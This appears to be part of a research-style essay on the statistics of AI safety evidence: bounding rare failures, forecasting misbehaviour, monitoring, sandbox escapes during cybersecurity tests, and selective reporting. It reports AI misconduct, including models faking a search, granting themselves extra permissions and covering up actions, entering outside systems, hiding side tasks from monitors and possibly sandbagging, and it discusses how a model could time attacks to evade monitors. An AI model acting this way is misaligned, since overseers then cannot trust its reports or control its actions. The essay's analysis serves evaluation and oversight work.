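Once a model has users, its developer can also see how it behaves outside tests. Suppose the invented developer releases its model, reads 3,000 real conversations and finds no serious deception, such as hiding the deletion of a customer's records. Before the new training, 1% of conversations contained such deception. If the training had improved behaviour only on tests, about 30 of the 3,000 conversations should contain it. Finding none practically rules out that possibility, which no result from a test the model might recognise could do.

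It is much weaker evidence that serious deception is very rare.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, its chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean uses, the bound is about 0.1%.

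The true rate of serious failures could be far lower, but the record can't establish that, just as a clean run of tests can't. If the product handles a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 serious failures daily.

Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the developer's checks detect only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(ns). With s = 0.25, the bound from the 3,000 conversations is 0.4%. User complaints are an even poorer basis for estimating a rate, because nobody knows how many people saw a failure and didn't report it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using spontaneous reports to classify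 how common a side effect is.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

Some uses of software need failure rates far below 0.1%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

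They calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of lasting another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, for the system to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

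A strong prior reduces the hours of clean running needed, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on the prior. In one version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior belief counts as extra hours of clean running. Someone who starts out thinking that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, and then watches it run cleanly for 1,000, ends up giving it an even chance of lasting 1,001,000. Littlewood and Strigini accept such priors only if they have a scientific foundation.

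Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system, total running time was nearly twelve times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but the estimated time between failures had less than quadrupled. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious observer can't simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence about the repaired system. Retraining a language model to fix a problem raises the same difficulty, because it can change unrelated behaviour.

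Language models have one advantage over aircraft in their volume of use. A popular chatbot could accumulate three billion conversations, enough in theory to bound its failure rate at one in a billion. But it would do so only after release, when any failure would affect a real user.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from fewer samples

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures before they happen. One is OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations from an earlier model's users. For GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. The team fixed the forecasts before seeing those rates. Over three releases, forecasts and real rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate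 overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. For the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in eight cases.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes most of the gap to differences between the replay environment and the real product.

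The team also searched about 700,000 replies from real use for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on its list. It found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would have given a tighter bound of 0.0004%, but the team required ten occurrences of a new kind rather than one, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The team still assumes that the search never misses a kind that occurs ten or more times. The main support for that assumption is one case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the same sort of search would have found before release.

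For a single prompt, researchers can reach lower rates by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does. They steer the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe version)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers. If the unsafe version gave harmful answers one time in ten, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, the estimate would be 1 in 10,000. The researchers report estimating probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The method's weakness is that the estimate leaves out any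 rare failure of the original model that the unsafe version never produces.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt in a sample produces a given bad behaviour. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, so the researchers can forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

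*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It instead breaks a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. Errors multiply too, so if the estimate for each of those stages were 20% too high, the final estimate would be about five times too high.

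These methods need a description of the failure, and examples help a lot. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic transcripts that show a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat sampling until enough real examples turn up and then training on those, but this doesn't work when none turn up. Searching with hostile prompts finds examples faster, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it shows where and how a model fails, not how likely the failure is.

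### Situations that ordinary use leaves out

The rule of three assumes that the observed uses resemble the ones that matter. Most conversations give a model no reason to deceive anyone. If only one in 1,000 offers a chance to hide a serious mistake, the developer's 3,000 clean conversations contain about three such chances. Honest behavior in all three is compatible with a model that would hide the mistake up to 63% of the time.

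Uses may also be less independent than they look. If failure depends on how a customer has set up the model, and the 3,000 conversations come from 30 customers, the developer has tested only 30 setups. Its upper bound on the share of setups that cause failures is about 10%.

A model that waits for a good opportunity to attack is the worst case, because its record shows no attacks until that opportunity comes. Anthropic argues in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a model which attacked at all would probably do so more than once, giving the company's monitors more than one chance to catch it. The supporting calculation assumes that a model attacks with the same probability at each of many opportunities, and uses the probability that makes exactly one attack most likely. Even then, the model attacks exactly once only 37% of the time, and otherwise attacks either never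 or at least twice.

This doesn't support the conclusion. Never attacking accounts for 37 of those 63 points. When the model does attack, it attacks only once 58% of the time. If it were half as willing to attack, that figure would be 77%. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to set its rate perfectly, but this supports the argument only if the model attacks too often.

Anthropic's tests of covert ability are better evidence. Staff asked models to take a harmless action at a given low rate. Some succeeded when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness, but in more realistic conditions every model tested stopped taking the action. A model that could tell when it would go unnoticed could wait for those opportunities instead of acting at random. When staff told Mythos Preview to attempt secret side tasks only if it was confident of escaping notice, it attempted only one task in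 one set of tests and stayed undetected about 35% of the time. In another set, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic treats this as limited evidence that the model can't reliably tell when it will go unnoticed, since the tests don't closely match the real dangers and the model might have underperformed on purpose.

### Earlier models as evidence for the next one

Anthropic also uses the record of its earlier models as evidence. It believes that none of them, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could have reliably hidden a consistent harmful goal through such heavy use, so a model with such a goal would have shown warning signs. Anthropic saw no such signs after release. It infers that its way of building models tends not to produce harmful goals of this kind, and that this is some evidence about Mythos Preview, which came from a similar process.

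Littlewood and Strigini examined the same kind of argument for ordinary software. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that it will succeed next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives 92% after ten successes. It treats each product as an independent trial of the same method, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Claude models are certainly not independent, because each learns partly from transcripts of earlier ones. That is a reason to expect them to be similar, but it also makes ten clean records weaker evidence than ten independent successes.

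Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. How much less weight to give it is a matter of judgement. For example, an evaluator who would be 92% confident if the new model resembled the old ones, and 50% confident if it didn't, would be 71% confident if both cases seemed equally likely.

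The argument will also weaken as later models become more capable, because it relies on earlier models having been bad at concealment. In one set of secret side tasks, the success rate in transcripts with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That rate is still low, but if it keeps rising, a clean record will become weaker evidence that a model isn't hiding anything.

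### What pilot use of Mythos Preview revealed

Anthropic's main protection against evaluation awareness is monitoring its own staff's use of its models, because real work contains no test for a model to recognise. The company concedes that this work is less varied and less hostile than its audits. Even so, early versions of Mythos Preview showed their worst behaviour during this internal use rather than in the evaluation suite. For example, they gave themselves extra permissions, and in rare cases they seemed to cover up what they had done.

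The evaluations had therefore missed something serious. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how much risk the model posed when staff first started using it, although training had shown loosely similar cheating. This is a strong argument for monitoring real use before a wide release. Such monitoring also carries risk, since staff and some outside pilot users were working with those early versions while the evidence came in.

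The cover-ups are too rare to find easily by ordinary sampling. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%). At that rate, an evaluator would need about 1.5 million completions that resembled real use for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. A scenario designed to provoke the behaviour could reveal it much sooner, but the evaluator would first have to think of that scenario.

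That rate also depends on what the monitoring can detect. A METR staff member who attacked part of the system found one strategy that it almost never caught. In a separate check, the stage that filters alarms for researchers forwarded four of five planted transcripts. It did not forward two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both.

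Anthropic believes the remaining risk from rare, unobserved behaviour comes mainly from changes in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of a new software framework. The model organism its audit missed had a flaw of this kind.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 it became known that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had entered outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents showed most clearly that what a model does in an evaluation can affect systems outside it. Anthropic had written in April that its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It still thought the model "somewhat likely to fail" to break out, partly because staff were using the model to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes.

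Safety engineers have long avoided relying on a single barrier like this. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

The incidents also show that a record can look clean because nobody checked it. Anthropic's main monitoring of internal use didn't cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, though the company kept logs of most evaluation runs for later investigation. So in the formula 3/(ns), s was close to zero for evaluations until somebody read the logs. A developer should count a use as clean only if somebody checked it.

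Whether the agents' safety training failed is a separate question, which depends on whether they knew their targets were real. An agent might be told to attack a practice target in a sandbox that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake. If it attacks a real company's system while believing the system is part of the exercise, the test setup has failed, and the incident is only weak evidence about training meant to make the agent respect limits. If it realises that the system is real and continues, the training has failed too.

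A controlled comparison could help separate these explanations. The developer would repair the sandbox, mark its boundary clearly, and add a way across that leads only to a decoy. It would then test copies of the model with and without the training. If both copies cross equally often, the training isn't working. If only the untrained copy crosses, the faulty setup becomes a better explanation of the original incident, provided the trained copy didn't recognise the decoy.

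The argument from earlier models is less affected because it concerns consistent harmful goals, and an agent can go too far in pursuing its assigned task without having such a goal. But a developer that sees no such goals in its models can no longer infer that the models won't cause serious incidents.

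## Surveys of published work, and how to check for selective reporting

Most people who have to judge a safety technique can't test it themselves or read the developer's logs. They rely on papers and system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. How much they should trust a reported match between a technique's results and its design depends on whether anyone outside the team has checked it and on what the team left out.

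### How much outside checking there is

Navaie ran a pilot survey of ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on adversarial testing and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. Nine discussed remaining risks beyond boilerplate, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the survey's standard for complete reporting.

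Ten papers are too few to support a strong conclusion. The 95% interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, so a quarter of alignment papers could have it. Navaie coded all ten alone, and nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Even in a larger sample, the measure would miss most replications, because they usually appear after the paper they replicate. Finding them would require a search for later work on each paper. A larger survey, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. If none of 30 papers cited any verification, the top of the interval would fall to about 11%.

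The nine papers that discussed remaining risks provide less reassurance than they seem to. Navaie separately audited eight alignment papers for structured lists of uncertainties and numerical estimates of the remaining risk, and the scores were near zero.

Researchers have paid more attention to developers' own reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of the evaluations as internal. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. These surveys don't measure how often the evaluation results were right.

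To find that out, researchers have to repeat the studies. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reviews what happened when other fields tried. In psychology, 36% of 100 repeated studies gave a significant result in the original direction, and the effects were about half as large as in the original studies. A project in cancer biology completed only 50 of 193 planned experiments, and the effects were typically 85% smaller than in the original papers. Comparable efforts in AI, such as a reproducibility challenge that began in 2018, are small. In safety research, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues came close to a replication project when they retested published defences, but they adapted their attacks, so the poor results don't show that the original numbers were wrong.

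Outsiders publish adverse findings about AI models, but it is hard to learn what came of them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

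The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that fixed a flaw without crediting the people who found it would count as not having responded. Silent fixes can also mislead readers. If a developer trains its next model on a flaw that outsiders reported, a better score on the outsiders' test is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How successes get selected

A developer can report a misleading success without meaning to hide anything. Suppose the invented developer tries its honesty training on three models and writes up the one that improved most. It rewords the grader's instructions after the grader flags some reports that look honest. It reruns conversations with garbled output, and stops when the score seems to have settled. Each decision may be defensible, but the developer made all of them after seeing results.

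*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices of this kind that researchers make when they study how AI models behave. They choose the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the seed (the number that fixes those random choices). They decide how many words, turns or tool calls to allow, when to retry, and whether to drop a refusal or count it. They also choose how to extract the answer, which measure to report, which statistical test to use and, if a model does the grading, which model to use and what instructions to give it.

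Twelve prompt wordings, three models, four temperatures, three ways of treating refusals and three measures can be combined into 1,296 versions of one experiment. If only 1% of them make a useless technique look good, the developer has about 13 to choose from.

Vaccaro demonstrated the effect with anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, language models' results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement away from the number. A researcher could pick a few versions and truthfully report that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. Readers would think the result was robust because the models agreed, although the researcher had picked versions in which they did.

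Experiments on people also involve many choices, but each extra version takes money and weeks of work. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on how AI models behave are cheap to rerun and easy to change, and the papers don't mention the versions that researchers abandoned.

Whole studies can also go unreported. Researchers gain little from writing up a technique that failed, and journals are less likely to publish such results. Companies control more of the process. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the leading developers largely determine what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. A developer that picks the mildest of five possible testers has selected for a favorable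 result before the test begins, and the tester may not know it.

### Attempts, plans and reruns

The easiest check is to ask how many versions the team tried. The answer can matter more than the result. In the earlier example, knowing that the team had tried twenty variants cut the likelihood ratio of a single pass from 16 to 1.6. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts they went through, which models they tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

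This check depends on people remembering every attempt and reporting it honestly. People forget attempts they regarded as debugging, and two teams may count attempts differently. An evaluator can do better by asking for automatic records, such as training logs or computing bills. Even these won't include attempts by other teams that tried the same idea and abandoned it when it failed.

A preregistration is a public record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It lets a reader detect a dropped measure, a changed stopping point or a prediction invented afterwards. Researchers using Vaccaro's template have to give the exact model versions, the prompts word for word, the grader's instructions and the rule for excluding responses. They also have to declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

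Preregistration exposes selective reporting only if somebody compares the paper with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans or protocols, and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. Researchers can also register a plan after seeing the results, which is much easier to do in AI than in medicine. Nobody can secretly run a five-year drug trial before registering it, but a developer can run an experiment on a chatbot in the morning and register the plan in the afternoon. The template therefore includes a question about pilot runs, but readers again have to trust the answer.

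There is some evidence that committing to a plan makes a large difference. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The first hypothesis found support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but it seems too big for that to explain all of it.

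An evaluator who distrusts the history can rerun the technique on models and tasks that the developer never used. This removes most of the advantage gained by selecting versions, and most of the advantage gained by overfitting during development. Rerunning doesn't help if the new test has the same faulty grader or the same clue that it is a test. If the technique fails on the new model, the evaluator can't tell whether the original result was a fluke or the technique works only on some models.

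### Patterns across many results

With enough published studies of the same technique, an evaluator can look for traces of the missing ones. Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), imagining journals filled with the 5% of studies that succeed by chance while the other 95% sit in drawers. He calculated how many hidden studies with an average effect of zero it would take to make the combined result non-significant:

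N = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)² / 2.706 − k

Here k is the number of published studies, and each z is a study's result divided by its standard error. Ten studies with an average z of 2 give 400 / 2.706 − 10, or about 138 hidden studies.

The formula's answer of 138 is too high if researchers hide only the failures. The hidden results then average slightly below zero, because the lucky ones were published, and allowing for this reduces 138 to about 59. A useless technique would produce ten such successes in about 200 attempts, leaving about 190 failures to hide. That many would be hard to believe for experiments on people, but Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 training methods in one project.

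A funnel plot, which Richard Light and David Pillemer introduced in *Summing Up* (1984), shows each study's effect against its size. Small studies should scatter around the same average as large ones, but more widely, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If the small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel is empty. But small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than selective reporting, for instance because the researchers applied the technique more carefully. The usual advice is not to conclude much from a plot of fewer than ten studies.

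In AI safety papers, the size of a study is also often misleading. If researchers train one model and ask it 10,000 questions, but the result varies mainly from one training run to the next, they have a sample of one. A funnel plot based on the number of questions would show the study as much more precise than it is.

*P-Curve: A Key to the File-Drawer* (2014), by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, proposes another method, which needs only the p-values of the published successes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. If a technique does nothing, p-values are spread evenly, so about 20% of the significant ones (those below 0.05) will be below 0.01 and another 20% between 0.04 and 0.05. If the technique works, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the shares are about 74% and 3%.

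The method is good at detecting researchers who stop as soon as a result becomes significant, because this piles up p-values just below 0.05. It is less good at detecting those who try many versions and keep the best. If every published result were the best of twenty attempts with a useless technique, 28% of the significant p-values would fall below 0.01 and 13% between 0.04 and 0.05. The curve would be skewed slightly toward low p-values, as it is when an effect is real, and with enough studies the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the technique worked.

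An evaluator also can't use a p-curve to distinguish a real improvement from an artefact of the grader, since both produce small p-values when the test has thousands of questions. Most benchmark articles don't use statistical tests to compare results, so an evaluator will often have no p-values to plot.

### Other analyses, equivalence tests, blinding and replication

An evaluator who has a study's data can run every reasonable analysis, not just the published one. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest and shows which analysis choices produced each. It shows when a conclusion depends on one convenient choice. It can't reveal a mistake that all the analyses share, and it covers only the data the researchers kept.

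Equivalence tests address claims of no effect, which are common in safety work. For example, developers may claim that training didn't make a model less helpful, or that a new tool didn't make it less safe. They often base such claims on a non-significant difference, but in a small test almost any difference will be non-significant. In an equivalence test, the researchers first state the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say two percentage points. They may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

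Suppose the invented developer gives 200 questions to the trained model and 200 to the untrained one, and both score 80%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6.6 to +6.6 points, so the developer can't rule out a loss of five points. To show that the models are equivalent within two points, it would need about 2,200 questions for each, even with identical scores. The developer should set this margin before it sees the data, because almost any result would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

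Blinding means hiding from the grader which model produced a response. It removes the effect of expectations that a label such as "after safety training" would create, whether the grader is a person or another model. It doesn't remove a bias towards something in the response itself, such as a polite warning. Style can also reveal which model wrote a response. An evaluator can check for this by asking the grader to guess, and the blinding has failed if the guesses are right much more than half the time.

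Independent replication can catch the widest range of problems because another team makes its own choices and mistakes. It can expose simple errors that no plan or statistical test would reveal. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams give the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), an economics paper widely cited by supporters of government spending cuts. Researchers who tried to repeat its analysis found missing data and calculation errors. But a replication that uses the original benchmark and grader will inherit their faults, and one paid for by the developer may go unpublished if it fails.

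### A worked case

Gringras (2026) used most of these checks in one study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A scaffold is a program around a model that gives it tools, splits up its tasks or has another copy review its answers. Developers usually run safety benchmarks on the model alone, and Gringras asked whether the scores still hold inside a scaffold.

The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on 2,617 questions from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, a critic, which was another copy of the model, checked the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, gave these to separate workers and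 combined their answers. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded responses, 2,000 came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

The preregistered plan set an equivalence margin of two percentage points. Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops with tools and with the critic were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals lay entirely within the margin. A reader who checked only for significance would therefore have counted both scaffolds as harmful, even though they hardly changed the average.

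The averages leave out a lot, and the critic is the best example because it is itself a safety technique. Gringras predicted that it would reduce sycophancy, and it did, by 2.1 points. It also raised truthfulness by 4.1 points. On bias questions where the passage doesn't give the answer, models correctly said so 98.6% of the time, up from 96.8%. A developer could publish those three results as three matches. But on bias questions where the passage does give the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a related experiment, strict instructions to check for bias made models say that they couldn't tell even when they could, which may explain the drop.

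Pooling the models' results hides just as much. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model resisted sycophancy. The last column comes from a smaller experiment that compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions.

| Model | Map-reduce instead of direct | Open-ended instead of multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −16.8 | +32.9 |
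| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.2 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.2 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Llama 4 | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| All five | +0.4 | +19.6 |

Reporting only the results for Opus would suggest that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic, while reporting only those for Llama 4 would suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple-choice questions and Opus on open-ended ones, so each company could truthfully claim first place by reporting only the format that favored its model.

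Gringras tested the 7.3-point drop in safety with map-reduce in a specification curve, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Safety was significantly lower with map-reduce in all 18 analyses. In a wider set of 384 analyses, 256 included map-reduce, and 233 of those also showed significantly lower safety. The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, more than either set contains.

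Scores did drop on these tests, but that didn't necessarily mean that the models had become less safe. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, most workers never saw the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Most of the 18 analyses would have found a significant drop whichever explanation was right, so the curve couldn't have shown which one was.

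The open-ended experiment has a similar weakness. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the 19.6-point gap may reflect the change of grader as well as the change of format.

The paper has nine logged changes from its plan, some of them later reversed. An earlier version identified refusals by searching for keywords, although the plan called for a language model as judge. Returning to the plan changed four of five exploratory findings. For example, the rate at which intermediate steps leaked information fell from 39% to 4%. But preregistration can also commit researchers to the wrong measure. The questions that Gringras had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, so a new set had to be added.

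Reading the raw answers exposed two errors that the statistics had not revealed. In a side experiment on commercial scaffolds, a program that searched for a single capital letter counted the word "I" as an answer. Correcting this shrank the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. The second error was that the program had not shown the models the options, so they never chose "unknown". Both false results had plausible explanations, so a reviewer might well have believed them.

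Blinding mattered only for the 19% of answers that a language model judged, and Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from these before the model saw them. The study still lacks independent replication. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work building the test software and was also one of the six models tested. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Gringras has published the code and asks another team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

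### Cost, exploration, secrecy and small literatures

Researchers complain, with some reason, that these practices take time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration increased stress and lengthened projects, though on the whole they recommended it. Extra test runs on an existing model take little time or compute, and keeping a log of attempts takes almost none. Repeating the training of a large model takes much more, so an evaluator can reasonably do it only for techniques on which a release decision depends, or repeat the training on smaller models and accept weaker evidence.

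Preregistration allows exploratory work as long as researchers label it, though others fear that fixed plans would discourage such work, which produces most new ideas. Gringras designed the open-ended experiment only after the main results had raised the question, fixed its design before collecting the data and called it exploratory. The experiment produced some of the paper's most useful results, but they need a confirmatory test on new questions before anyone relies on the exact figures.

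Confidentiality is a harder objection, because some safety tests reveal how to misuse a model and training methods are trade secrets. Developers can partly address this by disclosing less. For example, reporting the number of attempts reveals very little. A developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the plan but can later prove that nobody altered it. The developer would have to number its fingerprints, because otherwise it could publish twenty and reveal only the plan whose predictions came true. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that an auditor can see details withheld from the public.

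Developers accept outside checking in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside assessments can help to confirm safety claims and add independence, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also treats them as extra evidence. In practice, outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Most have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell how many attempts came before it.

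OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with four outside assessors is a poor basis for ruling out selective reporting, because OpenAI still chooses much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Transluce, another of the assessors, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these terms largely from the published announcements. The terms may well still allow a good test of a given model.

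A law could change this, depending on what it requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an Illinois act, SB 315, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to have an outside auditor check every year that they comply with the act. A developer could pass such an audit and still publish only its best results, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework.

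The last objection, that statistical methods for detecting missing studies need more studies than AI safety has, is right about funnel plots, since few techniques have ten comparable evaluations. A p-curve can work with fewer if the studies were large enough. If five significant results come from studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at least four of the p-values will fall below 0.01 about 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a useless technique. If the studies had only a one in three chance of detecting the effect, this will happen only 12% of the time, so a curve with fewer low p-values is little evidence against the technique. For a technique with two published papers, the evaluator will learn far more from the developer's log of training runs than from any pattern in the published results.
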